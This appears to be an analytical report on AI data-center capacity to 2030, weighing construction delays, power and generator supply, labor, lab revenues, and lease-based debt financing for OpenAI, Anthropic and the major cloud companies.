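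Sightline's study forecast delays worldwide, and the firm had recorded only nine cancellations. Bloomberg used Sightline's US figures, which Futurism (2026) gives as 12 GW due in 2026, with a third under construction. Headline writers then added cancellations to the forecast delays. Even Sightline's worst case would be a record year. In that case, 8 GW of the 16 GW would open, compared with nearly 6 GW in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

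Knuhtsen and colleagues object that the sample overrepresents speculative projects by new developers. They counted more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone. SemiAnalysis sells a competing database, so it has a reason to criticize this one, but its objection is specific and other firms could check it against satellite images.

Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) covers a later satellite study by SynMax, and The Register covers a later count by the investment bank Jefferies.

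| Source | Date in 2026 | Area | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | February | World | 5 of 16 GW due in 2026 under construction |
| SynMax | April | United States | 40% of sites possibly over three months late |
| Goldman Sachs | May | United States | About 60% of capacity due within a year will be on time |
| Jefferies | June | United States | 12 of 24 GW due in 2026 under construction |
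| SemiAnalysis | June | North America | Forecast for the end of 2026 changed by less than 5% in six months |

*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) quotes figures from a July report by the firm Currence. They are the same as Sightline's, including the total of 777 projects, so the report isn't a new count and doesn't independently confirm Sightline's result.

SemiAnalysis's stable forecast is consistent with widespread delays, because the firm had never expected the speculative projects to open in 2026. The counts differ mostly in which projects they include in the total.

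### A discount for announced capacity

Goldman Sachs provides the best basis for a discount because it compares scheduled openings with actual ones. Historically, 72% of data centers due within four quarters opened on time. Goldman expects about 60% of the capacity scheduled for the coming year to open on time, and 50% over two years.

The evidence is weaker for later years. Wood Mackenzie found that developers were actively working on only 33% of the 241 GW of disclosed US capacity, according to CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026). Requests to utilities are even less reliable, because developers often apply in several places for one project. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reports that Ohio Power's queue fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW when the utility made applicants commit money. In Texas, developers had requested about 357 GW for data centers by April, more than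 four times the state's record peak demand. SemiAnalysis considers 311 GW of that, or 87%, phantom demand.

| Status | Share to count |
|---|---|
| Already running | 100% |
| Due within a year | 60% |
| Due within two years | 50% |
| Announced for later | About 33% |
| Only a request to a utility | 13–43% |

OpenAI, for example, forecast internally that it would have 12 GW at the end of 2027. It had 1.9 GW running at the end of 2025, so it planned to add 10.1 GW in two years. Counting half of that as on time gives about 7 GW in total. The estimate should rise as sites open. If OpenAI has 5.7 GW at the end of 2026, as its spending suggests, it needs another 6.3 GW in 2027 to reach 12 GW. Counting 60% of that gives 9.5 GW in total.

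Cutting the 30 GW target for 2030 to 10 or 15 GW in the same way would be a mistake, because some of that capacity is already running and most delayed sites do eventually open. Delays in the examples above range from a few months to about two years. If everything slips by one year, OpenAI ends 2030 with the capacity it planned for the end of 2029, which is about 22 GW on the faster path worked out earlier.

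Goldman Sachs describes 13.6 GW in 2026 and 36.3 GW in 2027 as scheduled US additions, but both figures appear to be discounted for delays already, so reducing them again would count the delays twice. The 2026 figure roughly matches the sum of the 2.2 GW that opened in the first quarter and the 11.5 GW Goldman expects after adjusting for delays. The 2027 figure also fits its adjusted demand forecast.

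### The case that power is the limit

Equipment makers can't catch up quickly. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have already sold the next three to four years of output from their main product lines, and a new factory takes two to three years. Hitachi Energy announced a transformer plant in Virginia in September 2025 and doesn't expect to open it until 2028. Turbine makers are also wary of expanding because they built too many factories in the early 2000s, when an expected surge in electricity demand didn't last.

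Goldman Sachs expects the Mid-Atlantic, Mid-Continent and Northwest markets to have so little spare generating capacity that they may turn some data centers away. It expects much less trouble in Texas and Georgia, which are adding power plants.

Local opposition could block data centers in some of the places that still have power available. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* puts cancelled or delayed projects at $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports $64 billion of halted investment in the third quarter. The first figure includes delays, so the two figures don't show a decline.

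These amounts represent a small part of the 36 GW that Goldman Sachs expects the United States to add in 2027. If the $64 billion includes chips, it pays for 1.7 GW at $38 billion per gigawatt. If it covers only buildings, which CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* (2026) prices at $14–16 million per megawatt for the most demanding designs, it pays for about 4 GW.

Formal bans on data centers had little effect until the autumn. At least 12 states had moratorium bills by April. Knuhtsen and colleagues list four Indiana counties as having passed bans, but none of them had data centers. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide ban, and the state had less than 5 MW of capacity planned.

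The November 2026 elections made restrictions more likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress after campaigning for limits on data center construction, and voters approved dozens of local measures (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). The energy analytics firm Orennia estimates that 191 GW of planned capacity faces new risk (cited in Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Most of that capacity is in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, so part of the political risk falls in the states where power is easiest to get.

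"New risk" covers anything from a slower permit to a ban, so the 191 GW shouldn't be subtracted from a forecast. A federal limit would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. His administration had threatened to sue states that regulate data center growth, according to the Environmental Integrity Project (2026). State and local rules are the more immediate danger. Two days after the election, OpenAI promised to pay for the grid upgrades its sites need and to use less power when demand is high, which suggests it takes the opposition seriously.

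### The case that buyers can pay for power

Electricity is a small part of the cost of compute, so a developer can pay far more than the usual price for it. The calculation for 1 GW of IT power assumes an electricity price of $80 per megawatt-hour:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Facility power at a PUE of 1.3 | 1.3 GW |
| Electricity used in a year at 70% average load | 8 million megawatt-hours |
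| Annual cost | $640 million |
| Share of the $14.5 billion OpenAI paid per gigawatt-year | 4.4% |

If the price of electricity doubled, compute would become only about 4% more expensive.

Generators are also cheap compared with chips. In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar generators, according to a Financial Times report described in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). That is $2 billion per gigawatt, including installation. Supplying 1.3 GW of facility power would cost $2.6 billion, or about 7% of the $38 billion it takes to build and equip a gigawatt. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, a 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast post by Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean, also put power generation at about 7% of a data center's cost.

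Opening a site sooner is worth much more. A gigawatt earns $14.5 billion a year at OpenAI's 2025 price, so paying double for the generators makes sense if the site opens just over two months earlier. Patel and Dean argued that buyers could offer turbine makers margins high enough for expansion to pay off within a few years, even if demand later fell.

Suppliers have started to respond. Caterpillar now earns more from engines and turbines than from construction equipment, according to the Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update* (2026). Some US developers also buy transformers from Chinese manufacturers, and many order factory-built sections, which need fewer workers on site.

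### What the gas plans and Anthropic's purchase show

In October 2026, Better Data Center Project counted 177 GW of planned gas generation dedicated to data centers. That is most of the 225 GW the United States needs in the middle case, which supports the view that power won't be the limit. But developers are planning these plants largely because they can't get grid connections in time, so the plans are also evidence of the shortage.

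Much of the planned 177 GW of on-site generators will never be built. Cleanview's estimate that month was only 110 GW. In March, Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported 114 GW planned worldwide, with 2 GW operating and around 7.5 GW under construction. The head of Intersect, a power developer owned by Google, told Latitude Media that the pipeline was filled "largely with trash." On-site plants also need spare generators for breakdowns and maintenance, so 177 GW of generators would support less than 177 GW of data centers.

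Anthropic's purchase also supports both sides. It shows that a lab can get 1.7 GW of generators for a small fraction of what the chips will cost. But the seller, OnePWR, had ordered them about two years earlier, and Anthropic got them quickly by taking over OnePWR's place in the queue. Most of that capacity would probably have gone to another buyer otherwise. Anthropic's money did help, though, because OnePWR couldn't afford to complete the order alone.

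Higher prices in 2026 can therefore do little to increase the supply of generators in 2027, though they affect who gets them. They could increase supply a lot by 2029 or 2030, when new factories are running.

### Are there enough workers?

OpenAI's 1.2 GW site in Abilene had more than 5,000 workers. Patel and Dean scaled this up to 100 GW:

5,000 ÷ 1.2 × 100 = about 417,000 workers

That is the workforce needed to build all 100 GW at the same time. If developers spread the work evenly over five years and each site takes two years, only 40 GW is under construction at once. The same crews can move from site to site, so 167,000 workers are enough.

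But the middle case requires much faster building, because the world adds 167 GW of IT power over 2029 and 2030. With two-year construction times, nearly all of those sites would be under construction at the start of 2029. If the United States has 70% of them, it would be building 152 GW of facility power and need about 630,000 workers.

The country has about 8 million construction workers, so data centers would employ 8% of them. Electricians are a tighter limit. Assuming a third of the workers on a site are electricians, the sites would need 210,000 of the country's 800,000 electricians. Construction executives already report shortages of electricians and pipe fitters.

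The calculation leaves out people who build power plants and transmission lines. It also assumes that every site has as many workers throughout construction as Abilene did, which is probably too many. Wages will have to rise, but developers can afford it. If labor and equipment shortages raised the cost of the building by a quarter, the total cost per gigawatt would rise by about 10%. Training enough electricians takes years, so labor is more likely to delay sites than to stop them.

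### Do larger projects slow growth?

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would slow because larger projects take longer. A lab can rent a small number of GPUs immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. Building a data center takes one to two years, a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the lead time.

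Longer projects slow growth because investors want to see returns from one investment before they make another ten times larger. If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

However, a large campus can be useful before it is finished. Abilene received its first chips about a year into construction, while other buildings were still going up. Developers can also build many campuses in parallel, and ten take no longer than one if there are enough workers and equipment. Epoch AI acknowledged both points and thought the delay might be as short as four months for each tenfold increase.

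The slowdown hasn't appeared so far. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made the argument, and threefold a year in November 2026. Investors also haven't waited for each step to pay off, since Anthropic had already signed $900 billion of commitments.

The argument works better for resources that every developer shares. Ten campuses built in parallel all need transformers from the same few factories, and perhaps the same transmission line. If the whole industry grows tenfold, those factories and lines have to expand too, and they take longer to build than a data center.

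### When power could be the limit

We can compare Goldman Sachs's US forecast with the chip sales trend for the next two years. In the second row, we divide by a PUE of 1.3 and assume that the United States accounts for 70% of the world's additions.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| US data center capacity added | 13.6 GW | 36.3 GW |
| World equivalent in IT power | 15 GW | 40 GW |
| AI chips sold | 20 GW | 30 GW |

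Powered sites are clearly in short supply in 2026. Over 2026 and 2027 together, data centers add 55 GW of capacity and chipmakers sell enough chips to use 50 GW, but some of the new capacity is for ordinary computing. Powered sites are therefore likely to remain the limit into 2027 and could catch up with chips around the end of that year. If developers miss even the discounted schedule, the shortage will continue into 2028.

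We can only make a rough budget for 2030. Better Data Center Project counts about 200 GW of new fossil-fuel plants for the grid, besides on-site gas. These plans are as speculative as the others. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026) quotes a Global Energy Monitor report author as saying it was "nearly impossible" to guess which proposals were real. I count a third of both the grid plants and the on-site gas, as I do for other distant announcements. The existing grid could support another 76 GW if data centers reduced their power use for about 22 hours a year, according to a Duke study that Patel and Dean cite.

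| Source of power in the United States | Planned or possible | Counted |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity on the existing grid | 76 GW | 76 GW |
| On-site gas plants | 177 GW | 59 GW |
| New fossil-fuel plants on the grid | 200 GW | 67 GW |
| Total | 453 GW | 202 GW |

The middle case needs 225 GW, so this budget covers nine-tenths of it. If nothing else filled the gap and no sites moved abroad, the United States would have about 167 GW of AI capacity in 2030 instead of 185 GW, and the world about 252 GW instead of 270 GW. If developers built only a fifth of the planned plants, the world total would fall to about 213 GW.

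The budget leaves out solar, wind, batteries and nuclear power, which would help, but it is too generous in assigning all the new power plants to data centers. As of 2025, the three largest turbine makers expected to sell roughly 100 GW of turbines worldwide over five years, which is less than the 126 GW of new plants in the budget. Engines, fuel cells and new turbine factories would have to supply the rest.

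Power could therefore be about as tight as chips in 2029 and 2030. It is easier to expand than EUV lithography because there are many ways to generate electricity, but voters and local officials can block power plants and data centers, which they can't do with chip orders. The rules that states adopt in 2027 will matter most for 2030, since developers have to start building most of that year's sites by 2028.

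## Checking whether demand or financing limits growth to 2030

Even if factories and power plants can support 270 GW in 2030, companies will build that much only if customers pay enough for AI to cover the cost. Someone also has to supply the money a year or more before those customers start paying. Demand and financing usually weaken together, because lenders judge a data center by the rent they expect from it. But a lab can fail to find a lender while its sales are growing, or use money it has already raised to keep building for years while sales are flat.

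### What the two labs earn

The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Their combined revenue had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025.

Anthropic's IPO prospectus is the best source on margins because it gives results by quarter. The operating results below come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), and the compute costs come from Forlini and Sean.

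| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth from the quarter before | 144% | 47% |
| Compute and infrastructure cost | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 48% | 58% |
| Operating result | $1.0 billion profit | $0.6 billion loss |

In the second quarter Anthropic had about two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute. The ratio fell to 1.7 in the third quarter, mostly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute at short-term prices. If short-term compute costs about twice as much as compute on long contracts, buying the same capacity on long contracts would have saved $2.5 billion and reduced compute spending to 43% of revenue. The loss also includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

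OpenAI's position is weaker. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). In October, OpenAI had expected to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year (虎嗅网, *OpenAI被困在增长里*, 2026). OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is about as much as its annualized revenue and more than its actual revenue for the year will be.

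Investors are paying for the difference. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it forecast in January, and another $40 billion in 2027. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

The two labs' revenues aren't fully comparable. When a customer buys a model through a cloud company, Anthropic counts everything the customer pays, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Anthropic's lead is therefore smaller than reported.

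### The revenue that 30 GW needs

At the $14.5 billion per gigawatt-year that OpenAI paid in 2025, 30 GW costs $435 billion a year. The revenue a lab needs is

revenue = gigawatts × price per gigawatt-year ÷ share of revenue spent on compute

If compute takes half of OpenAI's revenue, as it did of Anthropic's in the second quarter, 30 GW requires $870 billion in revenue a year. That is 17 times OpenAI's revenue in November 2026, so its revenue would have to slightly more than double every year for four years. The table shows the annual growth OpenAI needs under other assumptions.

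| Price per gigawatt-year | Annual cost of 30 GW | Compute takes all revenue | Compute takes 70% | Compute takes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9.8 billion | $294 billion | 56% | 70% | 85% |
| $14.5 billion | $435 billion | 72% | 88% | 104% |
| $16 billion | $480 billion | 76% | 92% | 109% |

The growth rates in the third column don't allow for salaries or interest, so they would be enough for OpenAI only while investors covered its other costs. If revenue stays at $50 billion until mid-2027, the 104% in the middle row rises to 126% because there is less time to grow.

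OpenAI could still afford a lot of compute if its revenue grew more slowly. At 50% growth a year, its revenue would reach about $250 billion in 2030, and half of that would buy 9 GW at $14.5 billion per GW. At 75% growth a year, half of its revenue would buy 16 GW.

Anthropic needs less revenue growth than OpenAI because it starts with more revenue and has contracted for less capacity. Its third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year. If it spends half its revenue on compute, paying for 15 GW requires revenue to grow 44% a year at $9.8 billion per gigawatt-year, the price estimated for its Louisiana site, or 59% a year at OpenAI's price. Paying for 30 GW requires growth of 71% or 89% a year, respectively.

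Both labs have grown faster than this in every full year since 2023. Doubling in a year takes 19% growth per quarter, and Anthropic grew 47% in a quarter that disappointed investors. But no company has kept up such growth at this size. If compute costs what OpenAI pays and takes half of revenue, the two labs need $1.3–1.7 trillion in annual revenue to support their planned 45–60 GW. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion.

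You and Bye give two explanations for the labs' growth in 2026. It may be a single jump, caused by AI agents becoming good enough at programming in late 2025. OpenAI's revenue rose more than tenfold after it launched ChatGPT, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. Alternatively, each improvement in the models may bring in a new group of customers, so growth would continue as long as the models improve.

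Some growth would continue even if the models stopped improving, because many potential customers have barely started using them. You and Bye think that if the labs' combined revenue passes $300 billion by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if progress stops there. If the two labs earned all of that trillion and spent half on compute, they could pay for 34 GW at OpenAI's price or 51 GW at the Louisiana price. That is close to their low case of 45 GW, though they might not reach it until after 2030.

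Anthropic's valuation gives another estimate. PitchBook (2026) calculated that the company's $965 billion valuation in mid-2026 required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030. Half of that revenue would buy 18–23 GW at the Louisiana price, close to the 20–25 GW estimated earlier. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so investors now seem either to expect more revenue or to accept a lower return.

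The rest of the world's capacity also needs customers. In the middle case, subtracting China's 51 GW and the 26 GW for advertising and recommendations leaves 193 GW. At the Louisiana price, that would cost $1.9 trillion a year, 11 times the generative AI industry's estimated revenue of $175 billion in June 2026. The industry's revenue would have to grow about 70% a year just to cover the compute. Weak demand therefore threatens the world forecast at least as much as it threatens the two labs' plans.

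### What could weaken demand

Anthropic has committed years in advance to pay for compute, but most of its customers have made no similar commitment to Anthropic. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that businesses that pay by use provided about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had committed to $10.8 billion in future purchases, less than Anthropic earned that quarter. Anthropic owes its suppliers about $70 billion over the twelve months from October.

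So far, customers have stayed and spent more. According to Rijo, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that the customers it had a year earlier now spend nine times as much. But customers without long contracts can cut their spending quickly. Anthropic now offers discounts to businesses that commit to a minimum spend for several years.

Customers can switch away from OpenAI's models quickly. 虎嗅网 reports that GPT-6.2 took 5.9% of spending on models that developers build into their own software, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same point after its release. Most developers who skip one lab's model buy another's, so switching hurts the losing lab's lenders more than it reduces the world's demand for compute.

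Cheaper competitors affect the whole market. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Forlini reports that a new Google model was gaining market share in early December and that Amazon had just released its first open model, Ergo.

Lower prices can also increase total spending if customers use much more. In November the average price per token fell 39%, but use rose enough that spending grew 8%. Amazon saw the same pattern over a longer period, according to 央广网's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026). Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, processed nearly 17 times as many tokens in the third quarter as a year earlier, and spending by its Fortune 500 customers rose nearly sevenfold.

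If both Bedrock figures covered the same customers, the price per token fell by about 60%. At that rate, use has to grow 2.5-fold a year to keep revenue steady and fivefold to double it. Use of Bedrock grew much faster, but the models also improved during the year, so lower prices explain only part of the growth.

More efficient software has a similar effect on chip owners. Epoch AI's figures imply that each unit of computing power could run about 1.8 times as many AI agents as a year earlier, so agent use had to grow 1.8-fold to keep the old chips as busy as before. In *AI Capex Arms Race*, Dubach asks what would happen if the cost of running models fell 100-fold before the hardware had paid for itself, which over five years would be a 2.5-fold decline each year. Patel estimates that the cost of a given quality of model already falls far faster than that, yet chips have stayed busy because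 customers keep moving to better models and harder tasks.

The labs could also cut their own use of compute. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers and $9.7 billion on compute for research. The $9.7 billion may instead be the total, because the two figures add up to $12.1 billion, which would mean that Anthropic spent more in the first quarter than in the second. Either way, research accounted for at least three-quarters of compute spending. A lab that had to save money could cut research without immediately losing customers, so its demand for compute could fall faster than its revenue. It would hesitate, because research produces the models that keep customers from leaving.

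### How a lease becomes a loan

A lab doesn't need $38 billion of its own to get a gigawatt of capacity if it can convince lenders that it will pay the rent. Epoch AI describes how this worked for the $34.5 billion of debt behind Anthropic's first gigawatt of leased TPUs:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease the TPU racks for five years.
2. A company created only for this deal, called AI XPV Platform, borrows the money. The lenders are funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, along with Blackstone and several banks.
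3. The special-purpose company buys the racks as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages, so the debt grows roughly in line with the equipment that secures it.
4. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps Google make the TPUs, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then covers part of what the lenders are still owed.

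Broadcom's promise in the last step is a backstop. It covers only some of the lenders, who fall into three classes:

| Class of debt | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

*Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites Broadcom's quarterly report as limiting Broadcom's guarantee to $29 billion. The debt is on the special-purpose company's books, not Anthropic's, so an analyst who looks only at Anthropic's borrowing will miss it.

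A hypothetical default shows who would lose money. Suppose Anthropic stops paying after two years, when the special-purpose company has repaid two-fifths of each class of debt. The company still owes $18 billion to the A lenders and $2.7 billion to the B lenders. If the racks sell for $8 billion, all of it goes to the A lenders, Broadcom pays them the other $10 billion, and the B lenders get nothing. The B lenders recover money only if the racks sell for more than $18 billion, which is over half of what the racks cost two years earlier.

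The A2 lenders accept 2.75 percentage points less interest than the B lenders because they have Broadcom's backstop and are repaid first, so the backstop alone is worth less than the full difference. On $24 billion, 2.75 points is $660 million in the first year, or about 7% of the roughly $9 billion a year that Anthropic's gigawatt costs before interest and electricity. Anthropic could have afforded the higher rate, but it is much less clear that lenders would have supplied all $34.5 billion without Broadcom's backstop, since they lent only 13% of it without one.

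Similar loans finance the buildings. The companies building Fluidstack's 1.43 GW of data centers for Anthropic borrowed $15.2 billion before construction began, and Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

At the Lake Mariner site in New York, for example, Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building when the developer, TeraWulf, finishes it. Google's backstop for each lease begins only when that lease does. Until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish on time, which may be why they charge 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 lenders. In return for the backstop, Google received the right to buy TeraWulf shares.

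### How far the Anthropic example applies

Lenders supplied nearly $50 billion for this program, which Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute for the leading labs. It adds that Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 GW the same way by 2028, for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI.

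The conclusion is convincing for 2026 and 2027, but it depends heavily on one borrower. Anthropic's revenue rose more than fivefold in the months after much of the money was arranged, so lenders have not yet had a tenant in trouble. OpenAI is struggling to raise money from shareholders, even though its revenue is over five times what Anthropic's was when Anthropic announced the program. OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised about $11 billion by November 6. The comparison isn't exact because lenders, unlike shareholders, can sell the racks if the company fails.

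The structure also depends on suppliers' credit, which is limited. At $34.5 billion per gigawatt, 20 GW would need $690 billion of debt. If Broadcom backed the same share of it, its maximum exposure would be about $580 billion. Broadcom has promised much less. According to Forlini, Anthropic's prospectus lists $42 billion of potential financing from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. The $77 billion total would pay for the chips in a little over 2 GW.

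Suppliers wouldn't have to back all the financing at once, because Broadcom's exposure shrinks as Anthropic pays, and lenders may ask for less protection after a few years of payments. Park reports $71 billion of chip-lease debt for Anthropic within about 60 days, so the first deal was not an exception. But the 20 GW plan requires lenders to take far more risk on the labs themselves than they did in 2026.

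### Can the largest cloud companies keep paying?

Financing for AI compute depends mostly on Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rather than on special-purpose companies, because the labs rent mainly from cloud companies. These five companies are running out of spare cash.

Their investment has grown by about 70% a year since 2023, while the cash from their operations has grown by 23%, according to Epoch AI. In June Epoch AI projected that investment would overtake that cash around the third quarter of 2026. That is roughly what happened:

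| Company | When Epoch AI expected investment to overtake cash | Cash left after investment, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | Early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

The results in the last column come from 央广网. Alphabet and Meta ran short of cash sooner than the trend implied, although Alphabet also had to pay a $5.2 billion European Union fine. All five companies are still profitable. Accountants spread the cost of a data center over its working life, so a company can report a large profit in a year when it spends more cash than it takes in.

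The shortfall is small compared with what the companies can borrow, but it grows quickly. The next table assumes that capacity on the chip sales trend costs $38 billion per gigawatt. Its figures for the hyperscalers' cash start from the roughly $730 billion that the four companies above plan to invest in 2026. The bank Jefferies estimated that AI investment would take 92% of hyperscalers' operating cash flow that year, up from 41% in 2023 (New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026)). Dividing $730 billion by 92% gives a cash flow of about $790 billion.

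| Year | Chips sold | Cost with data centers | Hyperscalers' cash flow, growing 23% a year | Needed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 GW | $760 billion | $790 billion | None |
| 2027 | 30 GW | $1,140 billion | $970 billion | $170 billion |
| 2028 | 45 GW | $1,710 billion | $1,200 billion | $510 billion |
| 2029 | 68 GW | $2,580 billion | $1,470 billion | $1,110 billion |
| 2030 | 101 GW | $3,840 billion | $1,810 billion | $2,030 billion |

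In 2026 investors supplied money at a pace that would cover the amount needed in 2028, but only half of the amount needed in 2029 and less than a third in 2030. Five hyperscalers had raised $255 billion from bonds and new shares by early June, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). That pace comes to about $580 billion over a full year.

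If outside money stayed at about $600 billion a year, companies could afford 54 GW of new capacity in 2029 and 63 GW in 2030. Total chip sales by the end of 2030 would be about 50 GW below the trend, lowering the middle forecast from 270 GW to around 220 GW.

However, outside funding would need to grow by only 37% a year from its 2026 pace to close the gap in 2030, and it more than doubled in 2026. AI could also make the hyperscalers' cash flow grow faster. If it grew 35% a year instead of 23%, the hyperscalers would need $1.2 trillion from elsewhere in 2030 instead of $2 trillion. On the other hand, the table assumes that hyperscalers spend all their cash on AI, with nothing left for dividends or Amazon's warehouses.

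Investors could therefore finance the trend, but they would have to supply more money every year until 2030, before much of the capacity has had time to earn back its cost.

### What late 2026 shows

Hyperscalers were still increasing their spending in the autumn. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon said it would spend significantly more in 2027 than the $220 billion it planned for 2026. Analysts expect the largest companies to spend a combined $1.3 trillion in 2027, enough for 34 GW at $38 billion per GW.

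Microsoft was the only company to cut its plan, lowering its 2026 investment from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. It had $18.6 billion of spare cash in one quarter, so supply limited its spending, rather than a lack of money.

Shareholders were less patient, and Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% after its October results, their largest one-day fall ever, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. The rating agency S&P expects six large companies, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative cash flow after investment in 2026 and 2027, and doesn't expect a recovery until 2029. These companies will therefore depend on outside money in the years when they need to order most of the capacity for 2030.

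Bond investors were still willing to lend to such companies in mid-2026. Amazon sold bonds, and Alphabet also raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder. Selling shares reduces existing owners' stakes, but it creates no debt that Alphabet would have to repay if AI revenue fell short.

Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81 billion. The company already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it now has about $228 billion. That covers roughly three years of payments at the current $70 billion a year. By December 4 the shares were trading 45% above their offer price.

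So investors had plenty of money for AI in late 2026, but they were choosing more carefully among borrowers. OpenAI was having trouble raising $20 billion within weeks of Anthropic raising four times as much. OpenAI can wait a while to raise more. A person familiar with its finances told Fortune that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last about three years at the current rate if all of it is cash. But it plans to spend far more each year than it does now.

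### How falling demand would reach lenders

Anthropic's obligations show how a fall in sales would spread. Suppose its annual revenue drops 30%, from $68 billion to about $47 billion, and stays there.

Companies that rent out chips for short periods would lose money first. Anthropic could stop renewing short-term rentals, give SpaceX 90 days' notice, and cut its research. Other labs would probably be doing the same, so rents would fall quickly.

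Anthropic would then use its savings. In the first twelve months, it would owe about $23 billion more than it earned, even before paying its staff. After that, its commitments rise to an average of $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, so the gap would grow to $70 billion a year. With $228 billion available, it could keep paying until about the middle of 2030, or a year or two earlier once other costs are included. Lenders would see the shortfall years before Anthropic missed a payment.

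A backstop protects lenders well if one tenant fails, but much less well if demand falls across the whole industry. If such a fall led Anthropic to stop paying, a chip company like Broadcom would have to honor its backstop while losing orders itself, and the racks would sell for little because many owners would be selling at once.

New construction would stop long before that. Lenders decide on each new project separately, and few would finance a site while rents were falling. Most sites already under construction would still open, so capacity would keep growing for a while and then level off. A loss of confidence in 2028 would therefore reduce capacity in 2030 more than capacity in 2029.

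Neoclouds would be hit harder than hyperscalers because they depend on a few customers. CoreWeave's shares fell 12% on December 4, when reports appeared that OpenAI's revenue was flat. OpenAI is almost certainly one of CoreWeave's major customers.

### Why smaller developers run short of money first

OpenAI and Anthropic can pay for more compute than suppliers can deliver. Anthropic had over $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in September, but it couldn't get enough compute on long contracts, so it had to pay short-term prices. Offering more money wouldn't have made another powered site available that month.

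Other developers are in the opposite position. Every other company that mainly develops AI models had annualized revenue below $1 billion in its latest report, according to You and Bye. Spending $1 billion a year on compute would pay for 69 MW at OpenAI's 2025 price. Spending half that would pay for 34 MW, close to the 30–40 MW that Mistral and Reflection AI have.

They also get worse terms. Lending to a developer with little revenue and no supplier backing it would be like making the B lenders' part of Anthropic's loan without the rest of the deal. The developer would probably have to pay well over 8.5%, if anyone would lend to it at all. If it rents for short periods instead, it can get only about 27–36 MW for a year for $1 billion at late-2026 rents.

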